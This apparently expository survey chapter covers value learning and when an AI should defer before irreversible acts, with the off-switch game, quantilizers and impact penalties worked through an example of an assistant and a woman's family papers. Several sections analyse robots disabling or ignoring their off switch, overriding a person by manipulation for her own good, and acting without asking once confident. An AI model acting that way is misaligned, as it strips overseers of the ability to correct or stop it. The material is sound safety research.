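Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the person revise the objective at regular intervals. The person isn't guaranteed to gain from this if the system may sacrifice a large amount of an omitted attribute for a trivial improvement elsewhere before the next revision. The person is sure to gain if the system wastes no resources, the objective lists whatever the person currently cares about most, and the world changes slowly enough between revisions. The woman would first ask for more space, then stop the assistant when space and records mattered equally to her.

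RLHF can use a similar loop. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes a process in which people compare the current model's own answers, then developers retrain the reward model and optimise again. It reports that developers have used this process for Claude and the Llama models. The loop has people judge the cases that optimisation has made common. Once the assistant proposes the clearance firm for most boxes, the woman's next hundred judgements will mostly be about the firm, whereas a hundred boxes from the old record would include about one that involved it. She has to see the proposals before the assistant acts on them.

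Ackermann and colleagues try to get some of this benefit without new judgements by giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the model's current answers. Their method outperformed standard RLHF on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But their upper bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks only roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. Raising the largest weight from 1 to 100 would then require about 10,000 times as many comparisons to keep the same bound. Reweighting also cannot help with cases that nobody has compared.

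### Taking a learned reward to a new environment

People often infer a reward because copying old behaviour may not work when surroundings change. But in simulations by Villin and colleagues, copying could do better than inferring a reward if the evidence came from only one environment. The table shows each method's worst loss in new environments after 100 demonstrations.

| Method | Training environments about equally different | Some similar, others unusual |
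|---|---|---|
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copying method designed for varied environments | 0.049 | 0.245 |
| Reward inferred from environments the system chose | 0.029 | 0.126 |

The inferred reward was the better choice only when the demonstrations came from varied environments, and then it was much better.

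*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) examines where errors occur when a reward inferred in one setting is used in another. The expert demonstrations came from one version of a sepsis treatment simulator, and the policy was for another version in which patients responded differently. The usual method infers the reward first and then optimises it. With 2,500 demonstrated episodes, the squared error in its estimates of how good each action was averaged 5.4 over the data from the new version, but 82.7 over the actions its own policy would choose, counting every state equally. Estimating the reward and the new policy together reduced these errors to 3.2 and 6.7.

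The policy improved much less, with regret falling from 0.171 to 0.168. As with shaping, an error shared by every treatment in a state does not affect the choice between them, so a system can be badly wrong about how well a patient will do and still choose the right treatment. But its estimates would be a poor guide to whether the expected benefit justified acting at all.

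## When the evidence justifies an act that cannot be undone

How sure a system should be before it acts depends on what the person stands to gain or lose. Suppose destroying the boxes of family papers is worth 1 to the woman if she does not value them, because she gets the space, and −99 if she does. Keeping them for good is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that she does not value the papers, destroying them is worth *p* − 99(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), are above 99 to 1. If the odds start even and each discarded letter triples them, four letters give 81 to 1 and five give 243 to 1. So five letters are enough, and the expected gain is then (243 − 99)/244, or about 0.59.

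Now suppose the assistant can put the boxes in storage and settle the question later, when the woman has had time to look, and that the delay costs 1% of the gain. If she does not value the papers, she gets 0.99 instead of 1. If she does, she loses nothing. Destroying them now is better only if

$$p - 99(1-p) > 0.99\,p, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{99}{0.01} = 9{,}900$$

| Letters discarded | Odds that she does not value the papers | Value of destroying now | Value of storing and settling later |
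|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 to 1 | −0.220 | 0.978 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 0.590 | 0.986 |
| 8 | 6,561 to 1 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| 9 | 19,683 to 1 | 0.995 | 0.990 |

The required number of letters rises from five to nine. The possible loss is still 99, but the assistant now gains only 0.01 by acting at once, because it can get nearly all of the benefit later without the risk.

If a million assistants each destroyed a family's papers at odds of exactly 9,900 to 1, about 100 families would lose something they treasured. This breaks even in the calculation because the 0.01 saved by each of the other families adds up to the same amount as those losses. Anyone who thinks many small conveniences cannot make up for a few serious losses needs a stricter rule.

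The figure of 99 is also a guess about how much the woman values the papers. Suppose that, if she does value them, there is a 10% chance that her loss would be 9,999 instead of 99. The average loss is then 1,089. The required odds rise to 1,089 to 1 without storage, which takes seven letters to reach, and 108,900 to 1 with it, which takes eleven. Behaviour often shows which option a person prefers but not by how much, so the assistant may have little evidence about the size of the loss, the number that matters most here.

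### A doubt that more letters cannot remove

Suppose there is a 1% chance that only worthless mail reached the bin, and that the woman discards nine in ten pieces of worthless mail whatever she thinks of the family papers. If she does not value the papers, the chance of *n* discards in a row is 0.9ⁿ either way. If she does, it is 0.99 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds:

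$$\frac{0.9^n}{0.99\times 0.3^n + 0.01\times 0.9^n} = \frac{1}{0.01 + 0.99/3^n}$$

Five letters now give odds of 71 to 1, and nine give 99.5 to 1. The odds never pass 100 to 1, because the 0.01 in the denominator doesn't shrink as *n* grows. The assistant would need nine letters instead of five to justify destroying the papers if it had to choose today between that and keeping them for good, and no number of letters would be enough if it could store them.

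Counting discards could get the assistant to 9,900 to 1 only if it initially put the chance that the mail was all worthless below about 1 in 9,900. Looking at what she threw away would help more. A single postcard from her grandfather in the bin would show that the mail was not all worthless, though there could still be other explanations, such as an unusual week.

Some doubt about the evidence always remains. *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* gives the extreme example of cosmic rays flipping bits in a computer's memory and producing a record that leads the system to conclude that people would be better off dead. The essay treats this risk as small enough to accept, but it means that nobody can guarantee a value learner's safety with probability 1.

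### Option value and the value of information

Economists studying whether to develop wild land worked out the case for waiting in the 1970s. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) consider a planner who cannot undo development but may later learn what the land is worth undeveloped. Henry's example was a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forest.

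Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets the argument out in two periods. If the planner leaves the land alone in the first period, the choice is still open in the second. Let *B*(1, θ) be the later benefit of developing and *B*(0, θ) the later benefit of preserving, where θ stands for whatever the planner does not yet know. The option value is

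$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\{B(0,\theta),\,B(1,\theta)\}\bigr] - \max\bigl\{\mathbb{E}[B(0,\theta)],\,\mathbb{E}[B(1,\theta)]\bigr\}$$

The first part is the average result of choosing after learning θ, and the second is the result of choosing whichever option looks better on average. The difference can't be negative, because a planner who learns θ can still make the choice they would have made without knowing it.

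After five letters, the expected value is 0.986 if the assistant stores the papers and then learns what the woman wants, and 0.580 if it stores them, learns nothing and destroys them anyway. The option value is the difference, 0.406, which is about forty times the loss from the delay. After nine letters, the option value is 0.005, about half that loss. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the same rule for businesses, which should commit to an irreversible investment only when waiting costs more than the information it would bring is worth.

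Even a planner who is indifferent to risk, caring only about average outcomes, should wait. Such a planner will make irreversible decisions too often if they treat uncertain future benefits as certain to equal their average. Fisher admits to having made this mistake, along with "generations of benefit/cost analysts".

The value of information is how much better a person can expect to do by learning something before choosing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that option value is the value of information to somebody who has not yet acted. Learning next month that the woman treasured the papers is no use if the assistant burns them today.

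Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that grow in proportion to the amount developed. Later economists found exceptions when the planner can choose how much to develop and benefits are not proportional. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that the result still holds widely and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

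### When waiting is the mistake

Waiting has option value only if the decision-maker can learn something in the meantime, as the OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. If the woman had died without leaving instructions and nobody remembered what she wanted, storing the boxes would not settle the question. The assistant would still have to choose between destroying them and keeping them, with the odds still at 99 to 1.

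*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that delay often reduces the benefits of acting and can miss the chance altogether. Waiting can also do damage that nobody can undo. Suppose the boxes are mouldy, and there is a 5% chance that the mould will spread during the delay and ruin furniture worth 20 to the woman. Waiting then costs an extra 1 on average, which is as much as she could gain by getting rid of the papers. The required odds fall from 9,900 to 1 to about 97 to 1, and five letters are enough again. (Moving the boxes to a dry garage might be better than either.)

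Sometimes only the drastic act keeps the choice open. If doctors put an unconscious patient on a ventilator, they can withdraw it after finding out what the patient wanted, but if they wait to find out first, the patient may die. A system that avoids intervening whenever it is unsure would get this case wrong.

It can also be hard to decide what counts as irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, since time runs only one way. Nobody can give the woman back an afternoon spent sorting, but that loss is not in the same class as a burned diary. The calculation depends on how much of the loss somebody could later make good, and how much money or effort that would take.

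Gathering evidence can also burden or harm the woman. If she could settle the matter by answering a question, asking would be worth up to 0.406 to her after five letters but only 0.005 after nine. A single question about the boxes is probably worth the interruption, while 2,000 questions about individual documents may not be, especially if she is grieving. The assistant could learn a great deal by burning one diary in front of her and watching her reaction, but this would do the kind of harm that gathering evidence is meant to prevent.

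### The off-switch game

The value of information can also give a system a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot considering an act worth *U* to a human. The robot's objective is to maximise the human's utility, but it is unsure whether *U* is positive or negative. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off, and switching off is worth 0.

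Let π(*U*) be the probability that the human lets the act go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus that of its best alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

A rational human allows the act when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be positive or negative, even if it is very confident that the act is good. With the family papers, *U* is 1 or −99, and after five letters Δ is 99/244, or about 0.406. Δ equals the option value because the robot learns what the woman wants by waiting for her decision.

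The result holds only if the robot treats the human's decision as evidence about *U*. If it models the off switch as something that goes off at random, it has no reason to prefer waiting. The human must also choose reasonably well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

For people who sometimes make mistakes, they assume that the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and prove that

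$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

π′(*U*) measures how sharply the human's willingness to allow the act rises with its value, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the human's judgement, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it just as often but at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game (2017)* extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

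### Growing confidence

As a system learns, its uncertainty shrinks, and so does its reason to defer. In the papers example, Δ falls from 0.406 after five letters to 0.005 after nine and about 0.000007 after fifteen. By that point, a tiny drawback to asking, or a slight doubt about the woman's judgement, would outweigh it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty defers only to a perfectly rational human, and even then it is indifferent between waiting and its best alternative.

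Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, studied a robot that learns from a person's comparisons. They prove that if communication carries any penalty, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a rational person. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. When it kept only its single best estimate of the person's utility, as an ordinary neural network would, it never deferred. When it kept a range of possible utilities, it sometimes did. A robot that is certain of its estimate stops deferring just as readily when the estimate is wrong.

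Even a system that knows what somebody wants may need to ask, because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the person may know something the system does not. The assistant might be right that the woman has no interest in old papers and still not know that one box contains the deeds to the house.

Designers could instead make the system permanently very uncertain, but it would then be less useful, particularly when it has many acts to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend representing exactly as much uncertainty as the evidence supports. For example, with the 1% doubt about worthless mail included, Δ stays close to 0.98 however many letters the assistant sees. Deference fades only if the system can become almost certain, which that doubt prevents, but somebody has to build such doubts in.

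Accurate uncertainty may still not be enough. In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources may do better by disabling its off switch, learning from those sources and then deciding for itself. For example, the assistant might read the woman's emails and diaries instead of asking her.

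### Unwelcome information and misleading answers

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises two objections to the idea that uncertainty will make AI systems defer. The first is that they might not value learning. In 1967, I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse on average, but the proof assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update correctly on what it learns. It also assumes that learning does not change what the decision-maker wants or can do.

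Some theories of rational choice reject the first assumption. For example, they may allow a person to give extra weight to the worst outcome, and such a person may refuse information because it could be misleading. Designers might want AI systems to share this caution, since many people have it. The second assumption is hard to meet because exact updating can take an impractical amount of computation. A system that knows it might update wrongly will sometimes do better by refusing free information. There are therefore situations in which such a system would not ask, but they may not be common.

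Neth's second objection is that people's answers can be wrong. An assistant called Rob is considering booking Alice an expensive hotel, which Rob believes is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she will agree nine times in ten and the hotel will then be worth 45 to her on average. If there is a probability ε that her answer is misleading, asking is worth

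$$0.9\,(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 \;-\; 0.1\,\varepsilon\times 5 \;=\; 40.5 - 41\,\varepsilon$$

If ε is above about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking. Alice's answer might be misleading because of a bad connection, or because she is lying or deceiving herself about what she wants.

Rob could still listen to her answer before deciding, which by Good's theorem is never worse than not listening. But with ε at 2%, Rob would book the hotel whatever she answered. A system can therefore learn from a person without deferring to them, and an off switch does not protect people if the system treats a press of it only as advice.

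The 1.2% figure is low because an unwanted hotel room does little harm. Destroying the family papers could do far more, so deferring remains worthwhile at higher error rates. If asking is free and the woman's answer is misleading with probability ε, destroying the papers without asking is better only if the odds exceed 99(1 − ε)/ε. At 2% this is 4,851 to 1. In the kidney survey, people departed from their usual answers to divisive questions up to 14% of the time. At that rate the threshold is about 608 to 1, which six letters are enough to exceed. If the error rate is above zero, however small, the system will act without asking once it is confident enough.

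Neth accepts that a system with good reason to doubt a person's answer should sometimes overrule it, if the system's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human values correctly, and it now requires them to specify the right prior over those values, which may be just as hard.

Another reply is that systems might fail to defer only very rarely. Neth answers that people often send misleading signals, so there is no good reason to expect such failures to be rare, and that a single one could be catastrophic if the act is irreversible. Neth borrows an example from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, in which a system has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the system is confident enough that people would approve, it may go ahead without asking.

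### Overriding a person for her own good

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that can also change how a person behaves, by means ranging from manipulative advertising to coercive brain surgery. Suppose the system knows what the woman values. Her own decisions about the house are worth 8 to her, and the best possible decisions would be worth 10. A system that only maximises her reward gains 2 by taking control and making her decide perfectly. It always gains by doing this unless she is already perfectly rational.

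Perfect rationality would not necessarily protect her either. Suppose her own decisions lead to a life worth 10, but the system assigns a 1% probability to the hypothesis that whatever she wants after being changed is what she truly wants. It can choose what to make her want, so it picks something very easy to satisfy, worth 100 if the hypothesis is true. If her changed life is still worth 9.5 by her present standards, overriding her is worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.4 on average, more than the 10 from leaving her alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward outweighs a small probability.

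One objection is that people want to make their own decisions. If making her own decisions is worth more than 2 to the woman in the first example, the system should leave her alone. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model does not yet capture self-determination or mental integrity. A system might not learn from her behaviour how important either is, because nobody has tried to take her decisions away, so her record doesn't show how she would respond.

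The assistant also cannot be sure that she decides badly, because that judgement depends on assumptions about how people choose that her behaviour cannot confirm. If it wrongly concludes that she is a poor judge of what she wants, it will give less weight to her answer when she tells it to leave the boxes alone.

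## Methods that limit action to what the evidence covers

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop a system from overriding people by restricting what it may do on the evidence it has. When the evidence does not cover an action, the system asks for more evidence, copies people, or leaves things as they are, depending on the method. The methods also differ in what they count as covered and in how much useful action they give up.

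### When to stop asking for demonstrations

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a robot a rule for deciding when it has seen enough. The robot starts with some demonstrations, a human model, a limit on regret and a confidence level, such as 95%. It then takes these steps:

1. It calculates the posterior over reward functions, assuming that the person is Boltzmann-rational, and draws many reward functions from it.
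2. It finds the policy that would be best under the most probable reward function.
3. For each reward function it drew, it calculates that policy's regret as a share of the gap between the best policy and acting at random. A regret of 0 is perfect, and a regret of 1 is no better than random.
4. It sorts these figures and finds the one that 95% of them do not exceed, moving slightly higher to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 draws, it takes roughly the 960th smallest figure instead of the 950th.
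5. If this figure is within the limit, the robot stops asking. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration.

In a 5-by-5 grid with four features, the bound on regret was close to zero after five or six demonstrations, and the true regret almost never exceeded it. Trinh and colleagues calculated that Abbeel and Ng's formula would require about 1.6 million demonstrations to guarantee a regret of 0.1 in similar grids. The new rule needs far fewer because it uses evidence about the particular person giving the demonstrations, whereas the formula has to hold for even the most erratic person possible.

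They also tested a simpler rule, under which the robot stops collecting demonstrations once its policy has not changed for several in a row. The robot often stopped too soon. A stable policy may only mean that the latest demonstrations all convey the same thing, as five discarded insurance reminders would.

Eleven people then taught the robot two tasks, with a regret limit of 0.3. In the grid task, they had demonstrated the right move in 22% of squares when the robot signalled that it had enough demonstrations, compared with 45% under the simpler rule. They rated the resulting policies at 4.3 and 3.5 on average on a five-point scale, but the differences were not statistically significant. About 14% of their moves in the grid were mistakes. In simulations, the rule stayed more than 95% accurate until about 30% of demonstrations were poor.

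The rule does not account for how bad the outcomes beyond its confidence level could be. In the family papers example, three discarded letters make it 96% likely that the woman does not value the papers. At a confidence level of 95%, the assistant would stop asking and destroy the boxes, because its regret would be zero in 96% of cases. Weighing the possible loss of 99 required five letters, or nine if the assistant could put the boxes in storage. The rule would require the same numbers of letters only if somebody set the confidence level to 99% or 99.99%, respectively. Trinh and colleagues leave this choice to the person giving the demonstrations.

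The bound also depends entirely on the human model. A model that allows for scattered mistakes does not protect against a mistake the person makes every time. For example, someone who plans only four steps ahead and always walks to the small reward nearby behaves very consistently, so the bound would soon fall and the robot would stop asking while still wrong about what the person wants.

### Acting on the worst plausible case

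*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assumes the worst about anything new. The agent has a set of world-models that each predict the observations and rewards that would follow any course of action. A mentor, either a person or a policy that designers already know to be safe, can choose an action for it.

At each step, the agent takes the most probable world-models under its posterior until their combined probability reaches a share *b*, such as 95%. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It lets the mentor act if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case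 value is zero.

The main safety result concerns any event *E* that has never happened, such as the destruction of a diary. The probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-b}{c_E\,w}$$

Here *w* is the prior probability of the true world. The agent's prior also includes a copy of the true world in which every reward falls to zero for good once *E* happens, and *c*_E is the prior probability of this copy divided by that of the true world. Until *E* happens, the two worlds predict the same observations, so no evidence can rule out the copy. If *b* is high enough, the copy stays among the worlds that the agent considers, and causing *E* is worth nothing in the worst case. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor.

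The designers do not have to describe *E* or even think of it, which is a great advantage over methods that need a list of dangers. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If *w* is one in a million and *c*_E is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires a *b* of 0.99999999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so the agent learns about the true world. If that raises the true world's probability to one half, a *b* of 0.999995 is enough.

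They also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls towards zero. Neither proof shows how long this takes. The required calculations generally take too long to carry out, so the agent is a model for practical systems to approximate. The agent also observes its true reward after every action, whereas an assistant that learns from behaviour has to infer the reward.

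A precedent gives little evidence of how often an act is acceptable. In one example, the mentor chooses at random at every step between two equally likely actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of ½. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing the higher-reward action more than half the time. That is an improvement in this example, but an agent could also repeat a harmless act until it became harmful. For instance, many families have thrown out an old postcard but would object to losing all of them.

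### Instructions written with other situations in mind

People often tell a system what to do instead of showing it. Suppose the woman looks into a kitchen drawer full of expired warranties and says, "Throw out anything older than ten years." The instruction works for the drawer, but a system that followed it in the cellar would throw out her grandfather's diary.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a stated reward function as evidence about what its designer wants in the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that the designer is more likely to write down a reward function *r̃* if it leads to good results there:

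$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto e^{\beta\,V(\tilde r,\,r^*)}$$

In this formula, *r*\* is the true reward function, and *V* is the average true reward that a robot following *r̃* would earn in those situations. As in the Boltzmann formula, β measures how reliably the person chooses well. The robot uses the formula to calculate a posterior over true reward functions. The drawer contained no diary, so the instruction is equally likely whether or not the woman treasures diaries, and the odds that she does stay the same.

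The robot still needs a cautious way to use the posterior. If it maximised the average reward, it would act as if it were certain of that average and so ignore the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst of several reward functions drawn from the posterior. They tested it on maps where the designer had thought of grass, dirt and a target but not lava. In the simplest version, a robot that planned for the worst case reliably avoided the lava, while one that took the stated reward literally often drove through it. The cautious robot also mostly avoided the lava when it had 50 raw measurements of each square and no label for lava. Both robots did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot had to reason about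 behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which made it harder to tell where the stated reward was uncertain.

Planning for the worst case requires a reference point, because rewards have no natural zero. Suppose designers set the reward for one of two acts to zero under every candidate reward function. The robot will then choose that act unless the other is better under all of them. If the designers had set the other act's reward to zero instead, the robot would have favoured that one. In a preliminary test, the best reference point was the average outcome in the original situations, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to vary by case.

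This caution also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The assistant would save the diary, but it might also leave an uncashed cheque to expire in the cellar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask their designers further questions. The method also fails if no candidate reward function comes close to the true one, or if designers make systematic mistakes that the formula does not allow for.

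*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several situations. The designer writes a separate reward function for each one, and the robot combines them into a single posterior. This is easier than writing one function that works everywhere, and each new situation can reveal something the others did not. But the calculation assumes that, given the true reward, the designer's errors in one situation are independent of those in another. If the same person forgets about diaries in all ten rooms, the robot has much less evidence than ten independent reward functions would provide.

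### Choosing at random among ordinary acts

A quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor, limits how far a system can depart from what people ordinarily do. Given a distribution of ordinary acts and an estimate of each act's value, it keeps the acts with the highest estimated value that together make up a chosen fraction *q* of ordinary behaviour. It then picks one of these at random, with probability proportional to how often people do it.

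Choosing only from the top fraction *q* of ordinary acts makes each of those acts at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of ordinary behaviour, and this limit holds for any kind of harm, foreseen or not. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, reports that the expected harm is at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour when choosing from the top 10%, and at most a hundred times when choosing from the top 1%. No other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher estimated value.

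The table applies this to the record of boxes, 1% of which the woman sent to a clearance firm. The assistant thought sending a box there was worth 2, but it was really worth −10. Careful sorting, worth 1, made up 49.5% of the record.

| Fraction *q* | Chance of choosing the firm | Expected harm from the firm | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies her) | 1% | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.2 | 0.78 |
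| 0.1 | 10% | 1 | −0.10 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 10 | −10 |

When *q* is one half, the assistant nearly doubles its true reward despite being badly wrong about the firm, but at one hundredth it does as badly as it would by maximising the inferred reward. The best *q* depends on how common the misjudged act is, which the assistant does not know.

The limit is useful only if ordinary behaviour is safe enough. If people destroy something they treasure in one box out of 10,000, a *q* of 0.01 could raise the rate to one in 100. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If an assistant makes ten choices in a row and picks from the top tenth each time, a particular sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour. The assistant can avoid this by choosing among whole plans, but then it needs to know how often people carry out each plan.

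A quantilizer also gives up excellent actions that people rarely take. This is partly intended, because a strategy that looks excellent but is rarely used may have been misjudged.

### Penalties for losing options

Waiting has option value when a system may learn more, but a system can also protect options without working out what it might learn. In Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, the worry is that designers will correct a bad reward function only after a robot has already broken expensive equipment. They give the agent a set of extra reward functions that it does not pursue. Before each act, the agent calculates how much the act would change its ability to do well on each of them. It then maximises

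$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\text{scale}}\sum_i \bigl|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|$$

*R* is the main reward, and *Q*ᵢ is the highest total the agent could still earn on extra reward function *i* after taking action *a* in situation *s*. Doing nothing is written as ∅. The scale makes the penalty comparable across reward functions with different units, and λ sets its strength. Turner and colleagues found that this penalty made agents cautious but still effective even when the extra reward functions were random. Breaking a machine interferes with many possible aims, so the penalty doesn't have to specify which one the designers care about.

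Suppose the assistant is sure that the woman doesn't want the family papers, so destroying them is worth 1 and storing them is worth 0.99. If destroying them lowers its scaled total on the extra reward functions by 10 and storing them changes nothing, any λ above 0.001 makes it choose storage. This is true whether the assistant has seen five letters or five thousand, because the penalty does not depend on what it has learned about her. The penalty would protect her from a misleading sample, but it would also discourage the assistant from destroying the papers after she had thought it over carefully and asked it to.

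*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) identifies three limitations of the original method. The agent must work out the best policy for every extra reward function, designers have no principled way to choose λ to meet a safety target, and the method gives no guarantee about how often the agent will break a safety rule.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, tie the penalty to the evidence by using reward functions the person might really have. They count only losses of ability, not gains. With the family papers, the average loss falls from 0.406 after five letters to 0.005 after nine, so the penalty shrinks as the evidence builds up. Krasheninnikov and colleagues apply the penalty to single acts instead of whole plans, so a system can begin a useful plan and pause just before the step that would close off an option.

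This requires a sensible range of possible reward functions, which is hard to obtain when two sources of evidence conflict. A person may say she wants avocado toast but nearly always choose cake. Multiplying the probabilities from the two sources is correct if both human models are right, but it can give a badly wrong result if one of them is not. Suppose the woman's behaviour gives a 94.9% probability that she wants the papers gone, 5% that she wants them in a museum and 0.1% that she wants to keep them. Her statements give 94.9% for keeping them, 5% for the museum and 0.1% for getting rid of them. If all three options start out equally likely, multiplication gives the museum 57%, although neither source gave it more than 5%.

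Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead simulate behaviour that follows one source part of the time and the other the rest. They vary the proportions and infer a reward function from each mixture. Optimising any of these reward functions earns at least as much true reward as optimising the worse of the two sources, which is a weak guarantee if both sources are wrong.

They tried the method in a small kitchen where flour can become either pasta or dough, and dough can become either cake or toast. One source strongly favoured cake and the other toast, while both mildly favoured pasta. Their main method made dough, which could still become either favourite, and then paused. A more cautious version allowed for mistakes in each part of the two reward functions separately. It left the flour unused, since both sources might have been wrong about their favourite and right about pasta. That version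 is safer if the sources are badly wrong, but less useful if they are mostly right, because it makes nothing from the flour.

### Asking permission before risky acts

A system that asked a person to approve every act would be safe if the person always judged correctly, but it would save little work. In *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety*, Spielberg and Azaria (2021) propose that the system ask only about acts with a high potential for harm. Judging that an act could do harm is easier than judging whether it will. For example, sending a secret report to someone known only by their initials is risky whoever they are.

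In the proposal, online workers give examples of acts at five levels of risk, and a model learns from them to score the risk of new acts from 0 to 1. The score might depend on whether an act applies a risky verb to a valuable object, involves a dangerous substance, or involves something on a list of things the owner particularly cares about. Developers then ask several people whether they would want the system to request permission for each act in a dataset, and take the majority answer. They set the score at which the system must ask permission as high as possible while still catching, say, 95% of the acts that need it.

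The other 5% of actions that need permission go ahead without it. If 60 of the woman's 2,000 documents needed permission, the assistant would handle about three of them without asking. Labelling by majority vote also leaves disagreement out of the data. If 40% of people would want the assistant to ask before throwing out an old postcard, the act would still be labelled as needing no permission.

Spielberg and Azaria ran no experiments. They expected false alarms, because a simple model might react to the word "detergent" whether the system was adding detergent to laundry or to a salad. Current language models can easily tell these apart, so the method should now interrupt people less often. But better general knowledge would still not reveal that an ordinary-looking postcard was the last one its owner's mother wrote.

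In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) calculate an upper limit on the probability that an act will cause harm, and block the act if that limit is too high. They compare the problem to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true. Averaging the members' estimates can hide a danger that only one member recognises, and that member may hold the true theory. Only the highest estimate is sure to be at least as high as the true probability of harm.

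The method drops the least plausible theories, because consulting every conceivable one would rule out nearly every action. It ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Suppose α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest probability of harm given by any remaining theory never falls below the true probability of harm, however long the system runs. This holds even if the observations are not independent.

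With even prior odds that the woman values the papers and δ at 1%, α has to be below 0.005. After four letters, the theory that she values them has a probability of 1/82, or 0.012, so the method keeps the theory and stops the assistant from destroying the papers. After five letters, the probability is 0.0041. If α is just below 0.005, the method then drops the theory and lets the assistant destroy them. Lowering δ to one in 10,000 raises the number of letters needed to ten.

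Bengio and colleagues tested this in a game with ten options of unknown value, in which any payoff above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the game. With α close to 1, the method rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked nearly everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging over the theories, so in this game the guarantee did not clearly improve the balance between safety and reward.

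Even a version given the true probabilities often failed when it allowed each act a 10% chance of harm. Over 25 such acts, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. To keep the total risk below 1% over 2,000 documents, the assistant could allow a risk of only about five in a million per act.

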